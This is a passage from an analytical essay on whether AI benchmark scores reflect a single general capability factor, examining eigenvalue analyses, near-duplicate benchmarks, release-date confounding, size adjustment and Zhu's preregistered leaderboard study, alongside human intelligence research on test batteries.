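He interprets the figures as a rise and fall of the general factor. Until early 2024, developers all followed the same recipe of training larger models on more data, so the models differed mainly in size and amount of training data. Developers then began to specialise, for example in reasoning or code.

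The earliest and latest periods contain only three and four models, so they can hardly support this account. Krakauer gives their second eigenvalues as 1.24 and 1.88, both above the Kaiser rule's threshold of 1. These figures are too high by a factor of n/(n − 1), where n is the number of models. In the latest period, the first component accounts for 64% of the four units of variance, or 2.56, which leaves only 1.44 for all the others. The corrected values are 0.83, which fails the rule, and 1.41. Four models can produce only three components, whose eigenvalues average 1.33, so 1.41 is unremarkable. Krakauer himself calls the second factor suggestive and says it can't be confirmed with so few models.

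The fall from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods is better evidence, but each five-test figure comes from only seven models. The shares correspond to average correlations of about 0.89 and 0.72. With seven models, a single correlation of 0.89 has a 95% interval of about 0.42 to 0.98, and one of 0.72 has an interval of about −0.07 to 0.96. The periods also differ in length. Krakauer argues that models released within a few months of each other show almost no time trend, but the earlier period lasted about a year. MATH scores in his data rose an average of 34 percentage points a year, so general progress could have strengthened the correlations in that period.

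His measure of effective dimensionality has another problem. The measure, called the participation ratio, is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

d = (Σℓ)² / Σℓ²

The measure d equals 1 if one component has all the variance and p if all p components have the same amount. Krakauer reports that d rose from 1.3 to 1.9 in the five-test battery as reasoning models arrived. A d of 1.9 would require the first component to have at most 73% of the variance, but he reports 90% for the same 19 models. His eigenvalue table implies a d of about 1.2, and he gives 1.23 later in the paper. The 1.9 may be left over from an earlier dataset with fewer GPQA scores. If d is about 1.2, the five-test battery is almost as one-dimensional as the four-test one, for which he reports 1.1 to 1.2.

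### What remains after the first component

After removing the first component from the five-test scores, Krakauer found that MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. He calls the first pair reasoning and the second pair execution, meaning step-by-step arithmetic and code. Seven of the ten pairs of tests now correlated negatively, including GSM8K and GPQA Diamond at −0.80. He concludes that, apart from the general factor, models gain one ability at the expense of another.

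Removing the first component automatically creates negative correlations, so they are not good evidence of such a trade-off. Once the analyst subtracts a model's general level, scores above that level on some tests must be balanced by scores below it on others. If five tests were all equally correlated, every remaining correlation would be −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. The average in Krakauer's data was −0.24. The two clusters may still be real, but they concern only a tenth of the variance, and one was unstable, with the remaining correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond falling from 0.92 in the year to March 2024 to 0.13 in the following six months.

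Krakauer's strongest evidence supports the general factor. Newer models do better on almost every test, which makes scores correlate even if the skills have little else in common. When he removed the part of each score that a model's release date predicted, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77% with five tests and from 93% to 81% with four. But all the correlations stayed positive, from 0.47 for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond to 0.90 for GSM8K and HumanEval, and parallel analysis still kept one component.

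Adding a sixth test, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), made a much larger difference than adding the fifth. The first component's share fell to 62%. HumanEval's weight dropped from 0.45 to 0.20, and its correlation with the component from 0.95 to 0.39. Krakauer attributes this drop to the rise of tools that handle procedural tasks. But only nine models had all six scores. Most early models have no MMLU-Pro score, so the analysis covered a narrower range of models, which tends to weaken correlations.

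Adding a test to a score matrix often means dropping the models that have no score on it, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the new test from the effect of losing models. Losing models also discourages researchers from adding unusual tests. Zhu left MMMU-Pro, the only available benchmark with images, out of the main analysis because including it would have cut the number of models with complete scores from 96 to at most 66.

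### Near-duplicate tests

Adding several versions of the same test can create a factor that looks as convincing as the real one that several different tests of a skill can reveal. Suppose a battery contains three reworded versions of one negotiation test, which correlate with each other at 0.95 and with nothing else. They produce a factor with an eigenvalue of 1 + 2 × 0.95, or 2.9. Parallel analysis would keep this factor, although it would have discarded the one produced by the original test alone.

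Some earlier analyses had suggested that problems with a person's sense of self fall outside the five standard dimensions of personality. *Self-pathology, the five-factor model, and bloated specific factors* used questionnaires given to 1,553 people in three studies to show that a large enough group of closely related scales can form a separate factor even if the trait they measure belongs within one of the existing dimensions. Psychologists call this a bloated specific factor.

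Researchers who work with human intelligence tests try to avoid overlapping tests when they choose a battery. In *The dependability of general-factor loadings*, for example, Floyd, Shands and colleagues (2009) left out three delayed-recall tests that were derived from other tests in the set, because they expected the overlap to produce spurious results.

AI leaderboards are less selective. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, examined version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which has six benchmarks and scores for 4,576 models. BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the leaderboard's participation ratio, about 1.7, by less than 0.02. Removing IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, changed it by 0.30. (The bibliography of *BenchScope* contains several placeholder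 entries, so its figures call for some caution.)

A duplicate test also gives the skill it measures extra weight in an average. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, but the leader dropped to fourth and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) points out that the same can happen with tests of physical skills.

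Copies of a benchmark usually matter less in a large collection. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, gathered 148 benchmarks that developers had reported for 354 model configurations (models with particular settings), then listed some of the benchmarks again with the same scores. When every entry had equal weight, a configuration moved by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking. They reduced this to 0.63 by giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions.

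Similar benchmarks can still provide new measurements, so removing all of them would be a mistake. When Lin and Lin expanded a selected set of ten benchmarks to the full collection, the resulting ranking better predicted results on benchmarks left out of the analysis, and the average rank correlation rose from 0.765 to 0.802. Reducing the weight of similar benchmarks made almost no difference to these predictions.

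A high correlation does not prove that two tests measure the same skill. As Sha and Zhao acknowledge, current models may happen to be good or bad at both. Dropping one of the tests would then hide a distinction that might matter for later models.

### Whole benchmarks or single questions

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a test. It can be a whole benchmark, one category of questions, or a single question. The same answers can look almost one-dimensional at one level and highly varied at another.

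In a hypothetical set of ten benchmarks with 100 questions each, answers to two questions correlate at 0.15 if they come from the same benchmark and at 0.12 otherwise. Individual answers vary a lot by chance, but averaging 100 of them removes most of that variation, so the benchmark scores correlate at 0.76. The first component accounts for 78% of the variance in the ten scores but only 12% of the variance in the 1,000 questions. The participation ratio is 1.6 for the scores and 62 for the questions. Both results are correct, but the 62 mostly reflects quirks of single questions and does not mean that there are 62 skills.

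Sha and Zhao calculated a participation ratio of 29 from 153 models' results on the individual tasks in BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 practical programming tasks. Only eight components exceeded the threshold expected by chance, which they estimated by shuffling the data. When they compared random halves of the models, only one component was clearly reproducible, and a second was marginal.

Sha and Zhao argue that category scores exaggerate the number of dimensions by up to five times. On a leaderboard for function calling, in which models have to issue correct commands to other software, the second component accounted for 26% of the variance when they analysed the 20 categories and 5% when they analysed single questions. This may be because a category with few questions gets as much weight as one with many. But on MMLU-Pro they found more dimensions in the single questions. The participation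 ratio, which estimates the number of dimensions, was 1.1 for the 14 subjects and 6.8 for the questions. Neither level of analysis therefore always yields more dimensions than the other.

Comparisons between benchmark-level and subtask-level results are also unreliable if they cover different sets of models. The Open LLM Leaderboard had a participation ratio of 1.7 for its six benchmark scores and 4.5 for 43 subtask scores, but the subtask data covered only 188 of the 4,576 models. The choice of models alone can change the correlations between tests. Scores on the leaderboard's mathematics test and on MuSR, which requires reasoning about long stories, had a correlation of about 0.5 among all the models and −0.64 among the 188.

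*AI Cartography* analyses answers to individual questions rather than treating each benchmark as a single test. It uses many random samples of questions, with answers from more than 4,000 models on the same leaderboard. It compares six structures and favours one that combines a general factor with a separate factor for each benchmark. That structure predicted answers left out of the analysis better than a general factor alone, scoring 0.95 against 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Separate, unrelated benchmark factors predicted these answers equally well but fitted the correlations between questions worse.

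The general factor was stable across samples of questions, so it doesn't depend on a few particular questions. The benchmark factors are harder to interpret. When the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures still fitted well. All six structures underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks were related. The boundaries between benchmarks are therefore only a rough guide to which questions belong together, although most factor analyses take them as given by assigning one column to each benchmark.

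## Whether different test batteries give the same factor in humans

Psychologists have argued for a century about whether the general factor depends on the choice of tests. Its defenders have a strong argument that it mostly doesn't, which Charles Spearman called the indifference of the indicator. If every test measures general ability plus something specific to that test, the specific parts should largely cancel out in a big and varied battery, leaving much the same factor whichever tests the psychologist picked. A vocabulary test and a set of picture puzzles look very different, but they are equally good indicators of general ability if they load on it equally strongly.

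### Many tests and varied tests

Suppose two batteries have k tests each and no test in common. Tests in the same battery correlate at r, and tests in different batteries correlate at s. The total scores on the two batteries then correlate at

ks / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If tests from different batteries correlate as strongly on average (s) as tests within the same battery (r), the correlation between the two batteries' total scores rises as tests are added to each. With r at 0.45, a realistic figure for human tests, the totals correlate at 0.62 with two tests per battery, 0.87 with eight and 0.96 with thirty.

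If s is lower than r, the correlation between the totals approaches s/r instead of 1 as tests are added. With r at 0.45 and s at half that, it never exceeds 0.5, however many tests each battery has. This is because the tests within each battery share something besides general ability. Adding more tests of the same kind averages out the quirks of single tests but preserves this shared bias. Removing it requires more varied tests.

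Researchers can check for such a bias by fitting a general factor to each battery and estimating the correlation between the factors. This estimate corrects for random error and for variance specific to individual tests, so in the simple case above it equals s/r regardless of battery size.

### The same people, several batteries

Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) compared the general factors from three batteries of 11 to 17 tests, all taken by the same group of people. Floyd and colleagues give the correlations between these factors as 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. They also cite Keith, Kranzler and Flanagan (2001), who found a correlation of 0.98 between the general factors from two intelligence batteries of 12 and 18 tests.

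*Still just 1 g* (Johnson, te Nijenhuis and Bouchard, 2008) repeated the comparison with five batteries taken by 500 Dutch seamen of similar age and a somewhat narrow range of ability. The batteries contained many tests of perception and dexterity and few verbal ones, so the study was a harder test of Spearman's claim than another comparison of standard intelligence scales. The general factors from four of the batteries still correlated with each other at 0.95 or more.

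The exception was the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which consists of four sets of very similar pattern puzzles. Its factor correlated with the others at 0.85 on average and 0.77 at the lowest. Floyd and colleagues link these lower figures to the small number of tests. The similarity of the puzzles is probably the better explanation. A correlation between factors already allows for the quirks of single tests, but a factor drawn from four sets of pattern puzzles measures skill at pattern puzzles as well as general ability.

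### Loadings in small and lopsided batteries

Two batteries can produce similar general factors and still differ in how strongly a particular skill loads on them. Robert L. Thorndike (1987) studied this with 65 tests that the US Army Air Forces had used to select aircrew. He divided 48 of them into six batteries of eight, then added each of the other 17 tests to each battery in turn and recorded its loading on the general factor. The 17 loadings from one battery correlated with those from another at a median of 0.85 across the fifteen pairs of batteries, with a range from 0.52 to 0.94. A test's loading typically varied by about 0.07 from battery to battery.

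Floyd and colleagues used a similar design with scores from 1,409 American adults on the Woodcock–Johnson III, a large set of ability tests. They assigned 39 tests at random to five batteries and added seven other tests one at a time. The table shows the loadings of two of the seven, Visual Matching (processing speed) and Concept Formation (reasoning). The middle column shows how many tests in each battery Floyd and colleagues classify as at least partly measuring speed.

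| Battery | Tests involving speed | Loading of Visual Matching | Loading of Concept Formation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 8 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2 of 8 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2 of 8 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 4 | none of 8 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| 5 | none of 7 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

The reasoning test has almost the same loading in every battery. The speed test's loading depends on how many other speed tests are in the battery, so an analyst using the fifth battery would consider speed much less central to general ability than an analyst using the first. This is coverage bias, and it arose from random assignment rather than a preference for any kind of test.

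These differences are compatible with the near-perfect agreement that Johnson and colleagues found. If the general factors of two batteries correlate at 0.95, a test that loads at 0.45 on one of them can load anywhere from 0.15 to 0.71 on the other, by the formula that JLLJ traces to Yule and Kendall. A high correlation between the general factors therefore guarantees a similar ranking of people, but only loosely limits how much a skill's loading can differ between batteries when that loading is modest.

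Smaller batteries make the problem worse. When Floyd and colleagues cut theirs to two tests each, the loading of Visual Matching ranged from 0.43 to 0.81. Using factor analysis rather than PCA, they attributed 42% of the variation in loadings to the added test, 22% to the pairing of test and battery, and 20% to how that pairing changed with the battery's size. *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence* (Major, Johnson and Bouchard, 2011) describes a replication that added eight tests to batteries of two, four and eight, using data from a study of twins raised apart. It concludes that small batteries with a single factor do not represent general ability adequately.

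### Skills at the edge of the usual batteries

Human intelligence batteries also leave out some skills, and psychologists have studied several of them. Emotional intelligence tests, for example, ask people to identify the feeling in a face or choose the best way to calm someone down. *A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence* (Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren) revisits a 2014 analysis in which MacCann and colleagues compared models with one factor, several correlated factors, a hierarchy and a bifactor structure. They placed emotional intelligence one level below the general factor, alongside abilities such as reasoning and verbal knowledge. An ability at that level is related to the general factor but also varies independently of it. Leaving emotional intelligence out of a battery would lose some information but would not make the general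 factor misleading.

Motor skill is less closely related to general cognitive ability, and most psychologists had treated the two as independent. *Correlation of General Cognitive Ability and Psychomotor Tracking Tests* (Ree and Carretta, 1995) compared them in 354 US Air Force recruits. The recruits took four written tests of mathematics and language, and did three computer tasks with joysticks, such as keeping a circle on a moving aeroplane, which gave eight scores. The average loading on the general cognitive factor was 0.82 for the written tests and 0.34 for the joystick scores, so general ability accounted for only about 12% of the variance in a typical joystick score.

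Even the figure of 0.34 depends on a correction for how the recruits were selected. The Air Force had chosen them partly by their scores on the written tests, so the variance of those scores was only about a quarter of its normal size. A narrow sample can make related skills look almost unrelated. Arithmetic and vocabulary correlated at 0.32 among the recruits and at an estimated 0.71 in the unselected population. The correction raised the correlation between arithmetic and one of the tracking scores from 0.19 to 0.36.

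Chaiken, Kyllonen and Tirre (1999), in *Organization and Components of Psychomotor Ability*, found a stronger link by comparing factors instead of single scores. They gave 161 young adults at least four computer tests for each of four kinds of motor skill, along with a wide range of cognitive tests. All the motor tests shared one general factor. It correlated at 0.67 with working memory, the study's measure of general cognitive ability, and at 0.32 with a separate ability to judge time, which together explain about 55% of its variance. The remaining variance was more than noise, so people also differ in a motor ability that the cognitive tests missed. A further factor emerged with practice. It correlated at 0.49 with processing speed but was otherwise mostly unrelated to the cognitive abilities. A battery of written tests would therefore predict a beginner's general motor skill fairly well,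 but miss much of what distinguishes people after practice.

People hardly differ in how well they judge whether a stranger is lying. *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (Bond and DePaulo, 2008) pooled 247 samples and found that, after correcting for chance, the standard deviation of people's true accuracy was less than one percentage point. People differed more in how inclined they were to believe others.

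Factor analysis can barely detect a skill like this. Suppose each person judges 20 statements, and true accuracy averages close to 50% with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Luck alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 11 points, so less than 1% of their variance reflects real differences. Even a perfect measure of general ability could then correlate with the scores at no more than about 0.09. The low correlation would show only that these test-takers are about equally bad at lie detection, not that it requires a separate ability. Other test-takers, including AI models, might differ a lot from one another.

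### Thomson's explanation without a single cause

Even perfect agreement between varied batteries would not prove that one ability causes the scores. Godfrey Thomson, whose model Shalizi used in his simulation, argued from 1916 onwards that tests would correlate if each drew at random on a large pool of small elements, which he called bonds. Tredoux (2025) stresses in *A Gaggle of Gs* that Thomson never committed to a definition of a bond, which could be an inherited trait, a piece of knowledge or a habit of thought.

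Take a pool of 1,000 equally important, independent bonds. One test draws on 500 of them and another on 320. By chance they should share 1,000 × 0.50 × 0.32 = 160, and their expected correlation is the number shared divided by the geometric mean of the two selections:

160 / √(500 × 320) = 0.40

In general, if two tests use proportions p₁ and p₂ of the pool, their expected correlation is √(p₁p₂) = √p₁ × √p₂. This is a product of one number for each test, as a single factor requires. An analyst would find a general factor with loadings of 0.71 and 0.57, which would measure how much of the pool each test uses.

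Thomson's theory also predicts that different batteries will give the same factor. If every test uses 45% of the pool of small abilities, any two tests correlate at about 0.45, but the totals of two batteries of thirty tests correlate at 0.96, because each total comes close to a count of everything in the pool. Johnson and colleagues' results are therefore strong evidence that the general factor is a stable way of ranking people, but they don't show whether that factor is a single ability or many small ones.

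Tredoux, who sides with Spearman, objects that Thomson assumed what he set out to explain. He argues that a bond that can help with any test is already a small piece of general ability, and that the proportion of bonds a test uses is just its loading renamed. He also complains that Thomson did not explain how the mind would find the right bonds and combine their effects. These are reasonable objections to the theory as an account of the mind. If Thomson was right, though, no intervention could raise every score by improving a single ability, because improving one bond would help only the tests that use it, and each of them only a little.

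The important assumption for coverage is that every test draws on the same pool of elements. A skill that relies mostly on elements outside that pool would have a low loading on the factor, however many tests the battery contained.

### Which conditions hold for AI models

AI batteries easily have enough tests. Benchmarks correlate with one another more strongly than human tests do, at an average of 0.73 in Ilić and Gignac's data. At that level, the total scores from two separate batteries of ten benchmarks would correlate at 0.96 if both contained the same kinds of benchmark. Replacing ten sets of written questions with ten others should therefore hardly change the ranking of models.

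Most of the batteries lack variety. They consist largely of written questions, so they may resemble the Cattell test, with its four sets of similar puzzles, more than the seamen's mix of perception and dexterity tests. The nearest equivalent to Johnson and colleagues' design is the comparison between standard benchmarks and the tests adapted from clinical psychology, which found a correlation of 0.86 across ten models. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.97, so the true correlation could be as high as the seamen's or much lower than the Cattell test's.

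AI models also differ from the people in these studies in that they are not independent of one another. Krakauer points out that developers design each model to improve on earlier ones and train most models on overlapping collections of internet text. Related models provide less information than the same number of independent ones. With 96 independent models, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.81. If the 96 were twelve families of near-copies, the interval would be closer to 0.27 to 0.92.

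Krakauer also notes that developers optimise their models for known benchmarks, a feedback loop that human testing lacks. This could undermine the indifference of the indicator. If developers with unequal budgets all work on the same twenty benchmarks, r, the correlation inside that battery, goes up, while s, the correlation with skills nobody is working on, may not change. The general factor would then look stronger but predict performance outside the battery less well.

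## How release dates inflate the general factor

Newer AI models are better than older ones at almost everything, so scores on two tests will usually correlate if the models come from many different years. Similarly, height and vocabulary correlate strongly across a primary school because older children are taller and know more words, although tall seven-year-olds hardly know more words than short ones. Any answer to Epoch AI's question about whether general capability is deep or contingent must therefore first account for release dates.

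Researchers on ageing ran into this problem earlier, with age in the role that release date has in a score matrix. *Cross-sectional analysis of time-dependent data* (Hofer, Flaherty and Hoffman, 2006) showed that differences between the averages of age groups can make two measures correlate even if the rates at which individuals age on them are unrelated.

### The arithmetic of pooling

Suppose two benchmark scores have nothing in common except that both rise with release date. Their correlation is then the product of their correlations with date. If date explains half the variance of each score, each correlates with date at √0.5, or 0.71, and they correlate with each other at 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5. This is the one-factor model again, with release date as the factor. Across ten such benchmarks, the first component would explain 55% of the variance even if the AI models had no general ability.

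Real trends are often at least this strong. In Krakauer's data, release date explains between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Zhu estimated the overall capability of 757 models and found a rank correlation of 0.88 with release date. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that later models did better on most benchmarks when given a large computing budget, but that scores on HealthBench, a set of health questions, had almost no relationship with release date (rank correlation 0.07).

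The size of the effect depends on how long a period the models cover. Take two unrelated skills, and suppose that scores on each rise every year by one standard deviation, measured among models of the same age. If releases are evenly spaced over T years, the scores correlate at T² / (T² + 12):

| Period covered | Correlation between the two unrelated skills |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.08 |
| 2 years | 0.25 |
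| 3 years | 0.43 |
| 6 years | 0.75 |

Epoch AI cautions that a wide range of release dates can inflate its own benchmark correlations, and illustrates this with two benchmarks. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. Its results run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024. GPT-2 XL would score below Opus 4.5 on almost any test, so time horizons tend to correlate highly with other benchmarks that cover many years. Models released within a year or so of each other are closer in ability, so their order can more easily differ between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated*, the short version of the analysis, names time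 horizons and FrontierMath as benchmarks whose high correlations partly reflect long date ranges, since current models do differ on them.

A new kind of test can seem to belong to the general factor merely because newer models do better on it. Suppose release date explains half the variance in scores on a negotiation test and half the variance in the general factor, and the two are otherwise unrelated. Researchers who run the test on models from many years will find a correlation of 0.5 with the general factor, but they will find no correlation if they run it only on models released in the same month.

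A narrow range of release dates can have the opposite effect. Researchers often run a new benchmark only on recent models, while older benchmarks have scores going back years. The new benchmark may then look more distinct from the general factor than it would if it had been run on the same range of models.

### Two ways to remove the trend

The simplest remedy is to compare models of similar age. Hofer and colleagues similarly recommend studying people in narrow age groups, one group at a time. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 48 capability and safety benchmarks, analyzed 27 models released before October 2024 separately from 26 released afterwards, and reports that its findings held for both groups. However, splitting the sample makes every correlation less precise, and models released before October 2024 can still vary widely in age.

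Date adjustment, the method Krakauer used, keeps all the models in one analysis and subtracts each score's straight-line trend. If two tests correlate with each other at r and with date at r₁ and r₂, the adjusted correlation is

(r − r₁r₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

For the two unrelated skills that correlated at 0.5, the numerator is 0.5 − 0.5, so the adjusted correlation is zero. Real benchmarks stay correlated after the adjustment. Even GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, the pair with the lowest adjusted correlation in Krakauer's five-test battery, still correlated at 0.47. Given how closely scores on each benchmark track release date, their unadjusted correlation should have been about 0.76, and their date trends alone would have produced 0.58.

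### Adjusting for model size

Models also differ in size, and larger ones tend to do better on most tests. Kearns examined how much of the general factor size explains, using 4,395 open models and 19 multiple-choice tasks from BBH, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. For each task, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve predicting a model's score from the logarithm of its number of parameters (the model's adjustable values). The curve started at the score expected from guessing. Size explained 12% to 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the task.

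Subtracting these predictions lowered the average rank correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. The first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% to 49% of the total variance, and parallel analysis kept six factors instead of five. Size therefore accounts for a substantial part of the correlations, but most of their strength remains.

Kearns goes further and calls the general factor a proxy for scale. In a standard factor analysis of the same scores, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, and model size explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns's preferred analysis includes model size and assumes an S-shaped relationship between capabilities and scores. It has no dominant factor, and the three largest account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance.

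But the dominant factor broke up because of how Kearns transformed the scores, not because of size. When Kearns fitted a version with the S-shaped relationship but no information about size, the shares were nearly identical, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The fall in the average correlation is better evidence about scale, and it supports the weaker conclusion that size inflates the general factor without fully explaining it.

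### Zhu's test on leading models

Developers of the leading models mostly don't publish parameter counts, so Zhu used release date instead. The data come from a copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard saved on 6 July 2026. It listed 548 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. Zhu kept the 421 that had enough scores, and the main analyses use the 96 of those that had results on all twelve benchmarks.

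Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid work. They are GDPval (which covers professional tasks), Terminal-Bench v2.1, and two versions of τ-Bench (τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking). The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific and technical problems, long documents and following instructions. Zhu wanted to know whether the economic benchmarks measure anything the other eight don't.

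Zhu fixed four hypotheses before the analysis, one of them in two parts, with a numerical threshold for nearly every part:

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of common variance | 74.5% | Yes |
| The dominant factor follows release date | Date explains at least 30% of it | 50.5% | Yes |
| Date adjustment weakens it | Share falls by at least 15 points | 14.9 points | No |
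| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | Parallel analysis keeps such a factor | It keeps only one factor | No |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than an average does | Interval for the gain excludes zero, and most of the four benchmarks improve | Gain of 0.037 | Yes |

According to file timestamps, the plan predates the data by 59 minutes, but Zhu deposited it publicly only afterwards. Zhu also lists the departures from the plan, some of which matter for the results.

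Adjusting for release date lowered the first factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, a fall of 14.9 points that narrowly missed Zhu's 15-point threshold. The miss means little, because the 95% interval for the fall runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no fall or with one twice as large. Zhu had also chosen the threshold after misreading Kearns's change from 72% to 41% as the effect of removing scale, and kept it after discovering the mistake. The plan had called for one row per model, but the analysis used one per configuration. On the 89 distinct models with complete scores, the fall was 24.1 points, which exceeds the threshold.

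The share of common variance is an unstable measure in this battery. Zhu had to extract three factors to calculate it, and the split among them depends heavily on the details of the method. Using ranks instead of scores raised the first factor's share to 94.5%, a bigger change than adjusting for release date made. For 58 models with known training compute (the amount of calculation used to train them), adjusting for date lowered the share by 16.5 points, but adjusting for date and compute together lowered it by 9.3 points. The joint adjustment removes at least as much variance from every score, so the smaller fall is hard to read as a weaker effect of time.

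The number of factors is safer to rely on. Parallel analysis kept one factor both before and after the adjustment for release date, so release dates alone don't explain why scores on the twelve benchmarks are correlated.

When Zhu extracted three factors from the adjusted scores anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded on the same one, from 0.50 for τ²-Bench to 1.01 for Terminal-Bench v2.1. (Loadings can exceed 1 when factors correlate, as these did.) But two benchmarks outside the economic group also loaded highly on it: Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of difficult command-line tasks, at 0.82, and AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that penalises wrong answers, at 0.69. The factor is at most one for agentic work, with some other things mixed in.

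### How one factor and several can both be right

To test the last hypothesis, Zhu predicted scores on each hidden benchmark from the other eleven, once using their plain average and once using three factors extracted from them. To prevent leakage, Zhu re-estimated the factors for each group of test models without that group's scores.

The average alone explained 77% of the variance in the economic scores, and three factors explained 81%. The mean squared error fell from about 0.225 to 0.187, a gain of 0.037. The improvement was clear on three of the four benchmarks, but the interval for τ²-Bench included zero. The gain was 0.038 on the 89 distinct models, so near-copies of the same model did not produce the result.

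These figures come from ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks its coefficients to avoid overfitting. With two decision-tree methods, the three factors did much worse than the average, increasing the error by 0.23 and 0.18. A decision tree splits the models on one factor at a time, so with only 96 models it probably reconstructs an overall level spread over three factors poorly. The tree methods were also less accurate, so there is reason to trust them less. Still, Zhu's plan had not specified a method, so the positive result depends on a choice made later.

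Zhu found only one factor but predicted better with three. This is possible because a component can improve predictions even when it is too small to count as a factor under parallel analysis, which compares eigenvalues with those from random data. Before date adjustment, the second eigenvalue was 0.91, and parallel analysis required 1.57. That threshold is high because random data have no large component. In the real data, the first component accounts for 9.53 of the 12 units of variance, leaving an average of 0.22 for each of the others. The second component is about four times that average, so it can still add useful information to a prediction.

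Zhu attributes the disagreement partly to the small sample. More models would lower the threshold, but never below 1, so a second eigenvalue of 0.91 would still be too low however many models Zhu had. For this dimension to count as a factor, researchers would need to add more tests that measure it.

The three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by 0.048 on average, so the better predictions for the economic benchmarks are not evidence that those benchmarks are special. The whole battery, including the economic benchmarks, has more structure than one number can capture. Zhu didn't hide all four economic benchmarks at once, which would have been a harder test of whether they add something that the academic benchmarks lack.

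### A protocol for new benchmarks

Zhu turns the two analyses into a protocol for anyone who wants to show that a new benchmark measures something distinct:

1. Adjust every benchmark in the battery for release date, fit a factor model that allows correlated factors, and check whether the new benchmark separates from the general factor.
2. Hide the new benchmark and predict it from the others, once from their average and once from several factors. Check whether the factors predict it better, with an interval that excludes zero.

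A benchmark that passes both steps adds a new construct, in Zhu's terms. One that passes only the second shares some structure with the battery beyond the general level. One that passes neither measures only general progress again.

This last verdict can be badly wrong for a skill that has no other test in the battery. Consider a reliable negotiation test whose scores are unrelated to all the existing benchmarks. In the first step, it can't form a factor on its own. In the second step, neither the average nor the factors can predict its scores, so there is no gain. The protocol therefore classes the test as a repeat of what the battery already measures, even though it measures something the other benchmarks don't.

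Zhu recognises the problem and says that such a benchmark needs an external criterion. For negotiation, this could be the deals that models reach with real customers. Knowing the size of the prediction error would also help, because an average that explains 77% of a benchmark is very different from one that explains nothing. Researchers would then have to run the test twice on the same models to check that its scores are not noise.

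### When the trend is the ability

Date adjustment can also remove too much. Zhu points out that later models have newer training data and better algorithms, so part of what the adjustment subtracts is real progress. If developers have been raising one general ability year after year, release date is a good measure of that ability, and adjusting for date removes much of the ability too.

Suppose a single general ability accounts for 80% of the variance in each of five tests, the tests share nothing else, and release date explains half the variance in the ability. The tests then correlate at 0.8, and the first component explains 84% of the variance. Date explains 40% of the variance in each score, so adjusting for it lowers the correlation to (0.8 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or 0.67, and the first component's share to 73%. This 11-point fall is close to the 13 points in Krakauer's five-test battery,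 even though the general factor in this example is real by assumption.

A fall in the correlations after controlling for release date is therefore weak evidence against a general ability. The correlations that remain are more informative, because there would be none if the tests shared only a date trend. They show that models of the same age differ in their general level, but the cause could be size, training budget or the amount of reasoning the models do before answering.

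The adjustment can also remove too little of the trend. Zhu subtracted a straight line, although an S-shaped curve fitted the dominant factor slightly better. Any curvature the benchmarks share stays in the adjusted scores and keeps them correlated.

Whether to adjust for release date depends on what the analyst wants to know. Someone forecasting how next year's models will do on a range of tasks should keep the trend, because the forecast relies on it. A buyer choosing between current models should compare those released at about the same time, as Zhu recommends. So should a researcher who wants to know whether a new test measures something existing benchmarks miss.

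Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) still lists the reason for the correlations as an open question. One clue it gives is that the logarithm of METR's time horizon correlated highly with the Epoch Capabilities Index until the time horizon measure reached its limit. This could mean that general capability is largely the ability to keep working on long tasks. But both measures rose steeply over the same years, so they would have correlated highly even if they had nothing else in common.

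## Which skills benchmarks measure and which they leave out

Adjusting for release date only helps with scores that exist. A skill enters a factor analysis if someone has built a test of it, the test has been run on many models, and the test meets the analyst's inclusion rule. The remedy for a missing skill depends on which condition it fails. Some skills need a new test, while others have a rarely used test that needs to be run on more models.

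### Benchmarks and the jobs people do

To find out which skills have tests, researchers need a list of skills that doesn't come from the benchmarks. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, took theirs from O*NET, a US government database of 1,016 occupations. O*NET sorts jobs into 23 families, such as legal work or management, and lists 41 activities that occur across jobs, such as getting information, working with computers, and resolving conflicts.

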